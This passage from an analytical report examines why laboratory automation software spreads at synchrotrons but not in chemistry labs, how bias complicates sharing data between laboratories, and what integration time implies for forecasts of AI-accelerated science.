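The most successful case of reuse comes from synchrotrons, large facilities that produce intense X-rays for many experimental stations, called beamlines. The Bluesky software runs on 26 of the 28 beamlines at NSLS-II and has spread to the Advanced Photon Source and the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource in the United States, the Canadian Light Source, and Diamond Light Source in Britain. Zhu and colleagues do not say how many beamlines use it at these other facilities, but its adoption there is stronger evidence of reuse across sites than the 26 beamlines at NSLS-II, which share one operator.

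The best-documented reason is that these facilities already had a common control layer, EPICS, through which motors, detectors and vacuum pumps publish their readings and settings over a network. Ophyd, a companion to Bluesky, groups these readings and settings into devices that a Python program can use. A scan can then move a motor regardless of who made it. Someone still has to connect each new motor to EPICS, but Bluesky needs no separate driver for it.

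Chemistry laboratories have no control layer like EPICS that most of their instruments already use. HELAO's 13 devices would have been much easier to share between Karlsruhe and Caltech if they had all published their readings and settings in the same way. This is good evidence for the interoperability argument, but Bluesky was built on EPICS, so a laboratory without such a layer cannot get the same benefit by installing Bluesky.

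Several other explanations are plausible, although nobody appears to have compared their importance:

- **Software staff.** A synchrotron serves users for decades and can employ people to maintain its code. University groups often depend on students who leave. Maffettone and colleagues, two of whom listed NSLS-II as an affiliation, add that no leading US research university has publicly committed to treating a software engineer's code as equal to publications in career decisions.
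- **Public funding.** Facilities that do not compete for customers lose little by sharing software. But most university laboratories also receive public money and remain fragmented, so this cannot be the whole explanation.
- **Few suppliers.** A maker of specialised X-ray equipment may have only a few dozen possible customers, which gives the facilities more power to demand a common interface. A maker of chromatographs can ignore one university group.
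- **Similar tasks.** Many beamline experiments move a sample, expose it to X-rays and record a signal. Chemistry laboratories also have to pour, heat, filter and dry, and a common description of all these operations is harder to write.

Making software shareable also restricts its users. Rahmanian and colleagues call Bluesky a mature alternative to HELAO but say that it puts significantly more constraints on users. A facility with many similar beamlines has good reason to accept these constraints, but a small group that rebuilds its equipment every few months may prefer lighter software, even if other groups can't use it as easily.

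### Which problems were interface mismatches

The joint campaigns and shared programs ran into several kinds of trouble, and a better interface would have prevented only some of it:

| Problem | Where it arose | Interface mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar instruments needed different drivers | HELAO | Yes, in commands |
| The planner requested impossible mixtures | FINALES | Yes, in the description of the laboratory |
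| Groups had to agree on what data fields meant | FINALES | Yes, in meaning |
| Outside access through firewalls worried IT staff | Cambridge and Singapore | Partly, but mainly a matter of permission |
| Colleagues could not understand a working script | IvoryOS | Partly, but mainly poor documentation |
| The chromatograph failed | Cambridge and Singapore | No |
| Software missed a product's peak | Cambridge and Singapore | No |
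| Other projects wanted the equipment | Cambridge and Singapore | No |

The number of problems in each group doesn't show how much they disrupted the work. Most of the mismatches took up time before or between experiments, while scientists wrote drivers and agreed on definitions, whereas the equipment failure interrupted a running campaign. This fits the view that interoperability limits how easily groups can set up or join a laboratory, while physical faults do more to limit how much the laboratory produces afterwards.

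A standard for commands would also not fix all of the mismatches. FINALES let each laboratory keep its own drivers and still had trouble with units, limits and definitions. For joint campaigns, a shared vocabulary may therefore be more urgent than a universal driver. Groups that want to reuse each other's control software need both.

Keeping a link working could matter as much as making it faster to build. Suppose a link takes 12 months to build. If a standard halves the work, each campaign with new partners needs six months of preparation. If the original partners instead keep their link for five campaigns and spend one month updating it before each of the last four, they need 16 months, or 3.2 per campaign. Maintaining a link requires equipment that stays available and somebody whose job is to maintain the software. A synchrotron can provide both more easily than a university group with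 a three-year grant.

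## Whether data from one laboratory can be used in another

Laboratories can also help each other without a live link if one can use results that another has already recorded. A new laboratory that started with those results might skip many of its own early experiments. This possibility is one reason people who complain about fragmentation mention data as well as hardware and software.

A laboratory may be unable to open another laboratory's data file, a problem that a common format solves. It may open the file but not know what a value means, which good metadata mostly prevent. The values may also be biased because the original laboratory's instrument or operator gives results that are consistently too high or too low. Correcting this bias requires calibration or a reference sample that both laboratories measure.

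### Unreadable files and unclear values

Canty, Bennett and colleagues complain about opaque data formats in *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*. These formats are a nuisance, but the problem is fixable. Somebody has to write a converter for each format, and then any laboratory can use it, even on old files. AI agents that write drivers can presumably write converters too.

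Missing context is harder to fix. In a Scientific Computing World interview, *Burkhard Schafer* (2026), Burkhard Schaefer of the SiLA consortium gives the example of a pH meter, which has no information about the sample. A reading of 7.6 is useless if nobody knows what it came from. Written procedures have similar gaps. *A shared digital language for chemical syntheses in autonomous laboratories*, from Germany's federal materials institute (BAM), lists "overnight", "room temperature" and "slow addition" as phrases that a chemist understands and a machine can't use. A structured vocabulary like BAM's can prompt a chemist to record how many hours "overnight" was, but it can't recover that number from an old notebook.

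In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) measured how much context was missing from about 118,000 records that a scanning probe microscope had produced between 2023 and 2026. Their software could read the files, but they could match only about 20% of the records to a material, and only by relying on folder names that users had chosen. The rest contained nothing to identify the material.

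The archive also had no record of when users changed the microscope's probe, which affects every measurement. Kalinin and colleagues had to infer changes from jumps in the calibration values. They found 360 separate periods with a 25% threshold for a jump, and 489 with a 15% threshold. Users also tended to study one material for weeks or months, so an apparent trend over time could be a change of sample, and nobody can correct for this without knowing what the samples were.

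Practitioners disagree about how much metadata to require. Bai, Mosbach and colleagues wrote formal descriptions of their reactions and equipment before linking laboratories in Cambridge and Singapore. Schaefer, who runs a laboratory data management company, thinks such modelling often stops people from getting started. He would begin with a few consistent labels, such as a batch number that connects a reactor's readings to later quality tests. His approach would have made much of the microscope archive usable, though a batch number would not have shown that a probe was worn.

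### How a biased value misleads a planner

Suppose one laboratory tests reaction conditions that truly yield 80%, and another tests conditions that truly yield 82%. The first laboratory's chromatograph reads 5% too high, so that laboratory reports 80 × 1.05 = 84%, while the second correctly reports 82%. A planner that pools their results will choose the worse conditions, even though both laboratories use the same format and record complete metadata.

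The laboratories can find the error by measuring samples from the same bottle. Suppose the bottle contains a mixture that corresponds to a yield of 60%. The first laboratory reads 63% and the second reads 60%, so the first can divide its results by 63/60, or 1.05:

| Measurement | True value | Reported value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample, first laboratory | 60% | 63% | 60% |
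| Reference sample, second laboratory | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| First conditions, first laboratory | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| Second conditions, second laboratory | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The planner now makes the right choice. It doesn't need the true value of the reference sample, because the ratio between the two readings is enough to put the results on the same scale.

However, the chemists cannot tell from one sample whether the instrument reads 5% too high or a fixed number of points too high. If they assumed a fixed error of three points, they would correct 84% to 81%, which still gives the right order. But if the reference sample had corresponded to a yield of 20%, the first laboratory would have read 21%. The chemists would then correct 84% to 83%, and the planner would again choose the worse conditions. The laboratories therefore need either a reference close to the values they want to compare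 or two references at different levels.

A bottled sample also tests only the measurement. If one reactor runs hot, its yields may differ even though the chromatograph measures them correctly. To detect this difference, both laboratories have to run the same reaction, as Cambridge and Singapore did before their joint search. Bai, Mosbach and colleagues recommend accepting data from new equipment only if its results on such control reactions fall within an agreed tolerance.

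Repeating a measurement in the same laboratory does not help with bias. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) gives the standard model, in which result j from laboratory i is

Y = μ + L + E

where μ is the general mean, L is the laboratory's own bias and E is random error that changes with each measurement. The variance between single results from different laboratories is the sum of the variances of L and E. If L has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and E of 1, single results vary with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 points. Averaging 16 repeats in each laboratory only reduces this to about 3.0, because every repeat contains the same L. A laboratory can therefore get very consistent results and still be wrong, which is why *From Signals to Measurands* treats agreement between repeats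 as evidence of short-term precision only.

Random error is much less of a problem for planners than bias. In *ActMOF*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) used X-ray diffraction to score the quality of porous crystals. Reloading a sample changed its score by about 30%. When they added noise to a simulated search, the final best score fell by 8.8% under one common rule for choosing experiments and by only 0.3% under another. A planner can average out such noise as results accumulate, but more results from a biased instrument reduce its uncertainty around the wrong value.

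### How much laboratories disagree

An interlaboratory study can measure these biases. As *Advancing SERS as a quantitative technique* explains, one laboratory typically prepares the samples, sends them to the others, and compares their measurements. Few autonomous laboratories have done anything similar. According to Canty and colleagues, only a fraction report how repeatable or reproducible their results are, and there are no standards or incentives for such checks. The best figures therefore come from other fields, mainly biological testing, where results probably vary more than reaction yields do.

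Disinfectant test results can vary much more between laboratories than within one. The tests measure log reduction, the number of factors of ten by which a disinfectant cuts the count of microbes. In all four trials covered by *Requirements for the precision and reproducibility in the efficacy testing*, repeats within a laboratory had a standard deviation below 0.5, or roughly a factor of three. The standard deviation between laboratories was above 1, a factor of ten, in three of the four trials.

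A standard procedure does not guarantee agreement either. *Systematic statistical analysis of microbial data from dilution series* (2020) compares three laboratories that used the same standardised test on bacterial films. For one treatment, their results spanned four to five orders of magnitude, which is at least the difference between one surviving bacterium in 100 and one in a million. The comparison included only one experiment from each laboratory, so some of the gap may have been ordinary variation between runs.

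Laboratories' results can agree much more closely when they share more of the method. In *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements*, laboratories that used their own methods to measure antibodies against one coronavirus variant disagreed by 81–127%, depending on the sample. With a common method, the spread was 14–26%. Both ranges are geometric coefficients of variation, which suit results that differ by multiples. For antibodies against the original virus, the laboratories' own methods gave a spread of 150–314%.

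The closest agreement came from laboratories that also shared materials. *Development and Analytical Evaluation of Urine-Based Test for Detection of Pancreatic Cancer* reports a trial at three sites that all used the same batch of reagents and control solution. The variation between sites was 4.2%, 5.9% and 6.8% for the test's three reagents. Even variation this small would be enough to reverse the order of the 80% and 82% yields in the example.

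Large disagreements also occur outside biology. *Understanding Interphases and Interfaces of Battery Materials at the Nanoscale* cites two studies of solid-state batteries and their electrolytes in which laboratories reported significantly different performance from identical materials.

### Moving a trained planner

A planner that learns from one laboratory's results also learns that laboratory's biases. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, tested how the statistical model behind a planner performs at another site. The model predicted the size of liposomes, tiny fatty capsules that can carry drugs. Zhang trained it on 246 results from a laboratory in Latina, Italy, and tested it on 57 from a laboratory in Rome with equivalent equipment.

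The model's average error on the Rome experiments was 240%, compared with 39% in tests on the Latina data, and none of its 57 predictions came within 10% of the measured size. The predictions were too high in 46% of cases and too low in the rest, so a single correction factor could not have fixed them. But the Rome experiments covered conditions that the Latina data did not represent well, so the test does not show how much of the error came from differences between the instruments.

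A second model, for droplet size, was more accurate to begin with. Its error roughly doubled, from 5% to 11%, when Zhang tested it on results from four other publications. Its uncertainty estimates, which Bayesian optimisation relies on, also became unreliable. Ranges that should have contained 90% of the results contained only 55%.

A few local measurements can often correct such a model. Zhang replayed stored results as if they were new experiments and updated each model as they arrived. Within 20 measurements, the error fell to no more than 1.25 times its original level in 90% of the tests that involved a new laboratory, but in only 40% of those that involved a new device. This threshold is lenient for the liposome model, because 1.25 times its original error is 49%.

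The larger gains come from reusing data for a related problem, usually within one group:

- *PhaseTransfer* describes an autonomous platform that maps the conditions under which biological mixtures separate into droplets. Data from earlier maps cut the measurements it needed by about half compared with a planner that started from scratch.
- Sheng and colleagues used 95 syntheses of one porous crystal to guide the search for six related ones. They adjusted the old model to the new results after every round, and all six searches produced crystals within 12 experiments each.
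- Senthil Vel, Llobet and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer learning for reaction optimisation*, review a project on sugar chemistry in which the first search found its best result at experiment 63. A search on a related sugar, which started with those data, needed only 23. The second sugar may simply have been easier to optimise, and the yields changed when the chemists repeated reactions by hand on a larger scale.

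Senthil Vel and colleagues also describe cases where earlier data made the search worse. In one, chemists changed both a starting material and the reagent that joins it to another molecule. The planner with the earlier data tried many conditions that gave low yields, while one that started from scratch improved steadily. When the chemists changed only the reagent, the earlier data helped. The review warns that a laboratory may not notice the harm unless it also runs an ordinary search for comparison, which uses up some of the experiments that the earlier data was meant to save.

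The closest example to a change of site is a move from a laboratory reactor to an industrial one. The planner adapted its model with only three new measurements, but it then searched a small region of the possible conditions. All three measured yields were fairly low, so Senthil Vel and colleagues are cautious about how well the method worked.

One way to make a planner less vulnerable to bias is to have it treat each laboratory's results as a separate data set and give more weight to those that correctly rank the new laboratory's experiments. A laboratory that reads 5% too high would still rank the two yields in the example correctly if it tested both, reporting them as 84% and 86.1%. Senthil Vel and colleagues know of only simulated tests of this weighting method in reaction optimisation. The method also requires a record of where each result came from. The cleaned version of the liposome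 data had no column for the laboratory, so anyone who used it would have mixed the two sites without knowing. Zhang had to go back to the raw files to find this information.

Transferring data is worthwhile only if it saves more experiments than it takes to check and correct for differences between the laboratories. Suppose a search needs 40 experiments from scratch and 20 with another laboratory's data. If the correction takes five extra experiments, the transfer saves 15. If the correction takes 20, the transfer saves none.

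### Whether formats matter as much as hardware and software

Data formats matter less than hardware and software to the argument that fragmentation limits the spread of autonomous laboratories. A new laboratory cannot run without drivers, whereas data from other laboratories would mainly make it faster. Most of the evidence for that speedup comes from groups that reused their own data.

Metadata deserve more attention than formats because missing metadata often cannot be recovered. A programmer can write a format converter years later, but it cannot recover a sample name that nobody recorded. Reference samples also deserve more attention than they get. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes combining them with a common format. A second laboratory would repeat the workflow on reference or matched samples, and its results would have to agree with the first laboratory's within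 a margin set in advance. Any local changes to the workflow would be recorded separately.

The best argument for giving data equal standing is that large shared collections have already transformed some fields. Kalinin and colleagues cite AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting protein structures that depended on decades of data in standard forms. Pooling results from many laboratories can also reduce bias. If 100 laboratories measured the same conditions and their biases were independent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the bias in the average would have a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

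But autonomous laboratories rarely measure the same conditions 100 times, because their planners are supposed to avoid repeating experiments. Kalinin and colleagues also consider microscopy data harder to reuse than structural biology data, since the meaning of an image can depend on the probe, the calibration and what the instrument did beforehand. Reaction yields probably fall in between. A common format would be most valuable for measurements that depend little on the instrument. For other measurements, it would also need to include results from reference samples.

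## What this implies for forecasts of automated experimental research

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up science usually start with how capable the models will become. For chemistry and biology, forecasters also need to know how many laboratories can run the models' experiments and how long a laboratory takes to switch to a new problem. The best-known forecasts cover the slowness of experiments more than where they will happen.

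### What forecasters assume about experiments

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

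Amodei did not expect experiments to speed up as much as thinking. Cells grow at a fixed rate and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so he doubted that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. But he thought most major discoveries are independent of each other, which would let scientists pursue many at once.

The AI in this forecast either controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students, so it doesn't need autonomous laboratories at first. People can already carry a sample between two instruments that cannot communicate, so interoperability would matter little until robots took over. The forecast depends on having enough people and equipment for the extra experiments, but Amodei does not estimate how much of either they would require. He argues that biology is mainly short of good ideas. He estimates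 that about one major discovery a year drives perhaps more than half of the field's progress, and the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anybody realised that it could edit genes.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates how much AI research effort would have to grow to produce a century of progress across all technology in a decade. If thinking were the only input, a 1,000-fold increase would be enough. The paper raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so the forecast would still hold if the required increase were 1,000 times larger than the paper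 estimates.

That margin is less reassuring than it looks, because the allowance treats thinking as an inefficient substitute for laboratory work. If a project needs six months of chemical reactions, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking may still leave most of the six months. The paper gives reasons to expect some substitution. AI could replace some experiments with simulations, design the rest much better and reanalyse old data. People would move into running experiments under AI direction, and robots would follow later. Old data may help less than the paper suggests, since Kalinin's group could match only about a fifth of its microscope records to a material.

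The paper also forecasts an average across fields. Its forecast could come true without any new autonomous laboratories, because mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. Amodei's forecast for biology requires many more or much better experiments. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* acknowledges that progress in some technologies may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for running experiments.

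Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They link to Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. This is a little unfair, because Amodei discusses slow experiments, scarce data and the rules for clinical trials at length. He and Kapoor and colleagues disagree mainly about how quickly intelligence can find ways around them. In Kapoor and colleagues' example from medicine, AI may find drugs faster, but trials still take years, so somebody has to work out how to make testing more efficient. The same reasoning would apply to a university that can connect a robot in a day but takes six months to approve the purchase.

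A more useful forecast for laboratories would follow the method in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI will be but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they work and what physical equipment they control, and then estimating how long the technology would take to develop.

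Suppose the technology is a better battery electrolyte, and finding it takes 20 rounds of 100 experiments. Each experiment lasts a week, and one laboratory can run 20 at once. One laboratory then needs five weeks per round, or 100 weeks in total, and five laboratories need 20 weeks. Fifty laboratories also need 20 weeks, because each round takes a week and depends on the one before. If the five laboratories must first spend 13 weeks adapting their equipment, the search takes 33 weeks, and a forecast that counted the laboratories but left out the time to adapt them would be about 40% too low.

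### How much time each improvement would save

The web essay *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* explains the basic arithmetic with a shopping trip. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. (The essay's main argument is more optimistic, because it expects greater intelligence to produce faster and more informative experiments, with more of them in parallel.)

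For a laboratory, suppose a first project takes 12 months: three to integrate the equipment, one to plan, six to run the experiments and two to verify the results. These figures are invented, as are the others in this model. If a project takes T months and one stage of s months becomes k times faster, the speed-up is

T / (T − s + s/k)

If a project takes T months and one stage takes s of them, removing that stage speeds up the project by a factor of T / (T − s). The 12-month project would take nine months without integration, a speed-up of 12/9, or 1.33, and 11 months without planning, a speed-up of 12/11, or 1.09.

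The second figure leaves out the quality of the planner's choices. A planner that needs half as many experiments would cut the running time from six months to three, which saves as much time as removing integration. But few published acceleration factors measure this kind of gain.

Integration takes up a much smaller share of the time when a laboratory reuses its equipment. If the laboratory spends three months on integration and then runs ten nine-month campaigns on the same equipment, integration takes 3 of the 93 months, or about 3%. Removing it would make the laboratory only about 3% faster. If each of the nine later campaigns needs another month of integration, the share rises to 12 of 102 months, or about 12%. If every campaign needs the full three months, it reaches 25%. A common standard would therefore save far more time for new and frequently repurposed laboratories than for an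 established one that keeps studying similar problems.

Campaigns can also be much shorter than nine months. The fluorine campaign on RoboChem-Flex took less than a week. If a laboratory spends 13 weeks on integration and then runs ten one-week campaigns, integration takes up 57% of the time. Integration's share also grows if better AI and robots shorten the other stages. If they halve the time for planning, running and verification in the 12-month project to 4.5 months, integration rises from 25% of the total to 40%. Integration is therefore a bigger concern for people who expect rapid progress in the other stages, unless they expect integration to speed up too.

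Different 12-month projects would make different views right. Running time appears in the table as a halving because reactions and measurements can rarely be removed altogether:

| Project | Months to integrate, plan, run, verify | No integration | No planning time | Half the running time | No verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3, 1, 6, 2 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Many custom instruments | 8, 1, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
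| Specialists plan every round | 1, 6, 4, 1 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Slow reactions | 1, 1, 9, 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.60 | 1.09 |
| A disputed discovery | 1, 1, 4, 6 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

Real projects resemble several of these rows. Argonne's battery molecules, which took weeks to decay, belong with the slow reactions. A-Lab is more extreme than the last row, with 17 days of experiments and more than two years until the formal correction.

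Central laboratories and AI agents do not need rows of their own, because they change who does the integration and how long it takes. A customer of a central laboratory skips the three months of integration but may have to wait for a slot. With a one-month wait, the first project takes ten months, a speed-up of 1.2. If the wait is longer than three months, building a laboratory would have been faster. If an agent cuts integration from three months to two weeks, the project takes about 9.5 months, a speed-up of 1.26. The first users of Anthropic's hardware standard connected instruments in hours or days, but fitting labware and testing the whole system could easily take the full two weeks.

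### How many laboratories there would be

Spread needs a separate model. In the earlier budget example, halving the cost of integration raised the number of laboratories from 12 to 16. That assumes money is the only limit. Suppose that in the same year manufacturers can supply equipment for 20 laboratories, there are enough trained people to run 14, and 30 groups want one. The number built is the smallest of the four figures:

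| | Funding | Equipment | Staff | Demand | Laboratories built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 20 | 14 | 30 | 12 |
| Integration costs half as much | 16 | 20 | 14 | 30 | 14 |
| It also needs fewer specialists | 16 | 20 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| The same, but few groups want one | 16 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 12 |

In the second row, the laboratories run out of staff before they can spend all the money. The third row shows why a standard might help more than its cost savings alone would. Twenty-eight specialists can run 14 laboratories if each laboratory needs two, but they can run 16 if easier integration cuts the average to 1.75, perhaps because laboratories share specialists.

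The case in the last row is a real possibility. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still early in development. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that most of the experiments people can automate are in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. A cheaper driver would therefore not create demand from a group that studies mice.

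Techpolitik raises similar doubts about selling laboratory time. Cloud computing took off because every business needs servers, but far fewer run experiments. The blog describes three ways autonomous laboratories could spread. Small suppliers could connect their products through shared standards, companies such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences could build closed laboratories for their own research, or open platforms could rent out experiments. The blog predicts that closed laboratories will probably come first and later open to outsiders, much as Amazon built computing infrastructure for its shop before renting it to others. In that case, the number of laboratories would depend mostly on whether a few companies make discoveries valuable enough to pay for more, and a common standard would matter less.

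If the extra laboratories are built, they account for most of the long-run benefit of easier integration. Suppose the cost and time of integration both halve, and the number of laboratories rises from 12 to 14. Each laboratory completes ten campaigns in 91.5 months instead of 93. Together they complete about 19% more campaigns a month, but the time saved inside each laboratory contributes less than two percentage points of that.

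Integration also takes up a larger share of total laboratory time when the number of laboratories is growing quickly. Suppose every new laboratory starts in January and spends its first three months on integration, while existing ones spend none. If the number of laboratories doubles that January, half of them are new, and integration uses 12.5% of all laboratory time that year. If the number grows tenfold, it uses 22.5%. Forecasts of explosive growth in robotic research are therefore more sensitive to integration time than forecasts of steady growth are.

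### What a tenfold acceleration would require

Amodei's forecast amounts to making biology about ten times faster. At that rate, the 12-month project in the example would have to finish in 1.2 months. That is impossible even if integration, planning and verification take no time, because the experiments alone take six months. Most of the acceleration would have to come from running more projects at once or choosing more valuable ones.

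If AI shortened the average project from 12 months to eight, each laboratory would work 1.5 times as fast, and a tenfold increase would take 6.7 times as many projects at once. If the average project also became twice as valuable, 3.3 times as many would be enough. Choosing better projects can therefore replace a lot of laboratory capacity, which is why Amodei's argument about good ideas matters so much to his forecast.

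There is a little evidence that AI can make such choices. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two from the literature, and an AI agent called Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. The result is impressive, but five drugs are far too few to establish how much more valuable the average experiment could become.

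The remaining capacity has to come from people or robots. People are more flexible, and both Amodei and Forethought's paper rely on them at first. But Google DeepMind says many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. Recruiting 3.3 times as many trained people would be slow, and using robots instead would again depend on how quickly laboratories can be connected and repurposed.

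### What each view predicts

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists for a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. According to Hall, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI.

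These answers count against the view that a shortage of ideas is the main limit, although a long list of hypotheses may still contain few good ones. They do not help much in choosing between the other views, because a scientist whose experiments are late could be waiting for cells to grow, for a robot to be repaired or for somebody to write a driver. The survey also asked only about recent experience, so each view's predictions have to be inferred from its arguments.

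If mismatched equipment is the main limit on the spread of AI-driven experimentation, the number of autonomous laboratories should rise soon after common interfaces cover most instruments laboratories buy, even if planners stay the same. Most of the growth should come from new groups and from laboratories that change problems often. Established laboratories should speed up only slightly. Forecasters who expect robots to replace people would need to add time for connecting and repurposing equipment, and the faster they expect the number of laboratories to grow, the more time they would need to add. Amodei's forecast would need less revision, because people could run the experiments in the meantime.

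If planning is the bottleneck, gains should follow the release of better models. A laboratory that replaces its planner should find better materials or reactions within months, using the same equipment and the same number of experiments. Forecasts based mainly on AI capability would then need the least revision. A model that scores far above 45 on TwinLab-Bench but barely improves the results of real campaigns would be evidence against this view.

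**Physical work and verification.** On this view, backlogs will keep growing, and candidate discoveries will increase much faster than confirmed ones. Mathematics should stay well ahead of experimental biology, where, as Zitnik writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who save time with AI already spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If confirmation kept lagging, Amodei's forecast of five to ten years for biology would probably be too short, but progress in mathematics and computing could still make Forethought's average correct.

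If scientists share central laboratories, the number who use autonomous laboratories should grow much faster than the number of sites. Counting only sites would then underestimate progress, so forecasters should count experiments and measure the length of the queue instead. Interoperability standards could remain rare with little harm. The number of sites would matter again if large customers kept asking for their own laboratories, as Strateos said some did.

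If AI agents can connect laboratory equipment, integration should get faster with each generation of models, including for old instruments that follow no standard. This view and the interoperability view both predict that more laboratories will adopt AI-driven experimentation as integration gets easier, but if agents are enough, the number should rise before manufacturers agree on standards. Forecasters would not need a separate allowance for integration, because the models that plan the experiments would also connect the equipment. They would still need to allow for reactions, repairs and verification, which would take up a larger share of each project once integration was quick.

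Kapoor and colleagues' argument could hold under any of these outcomes, because it is mainly about what happens after a discovery. If laboratories confirmed ten times as many promising drugs but the number reaching patients barely changed, Amodei would have been right about the research and too optimistic about its effect on health. He expects an effective drug to take about a year from start to finish, partly because regulators would approve treatments with large benefits faster. A chemical process that needs no clinical trial could come into use much sooner after its discovery, so forecasts for chemistry and medicine should differ even if their laboratories improve at the same rate.
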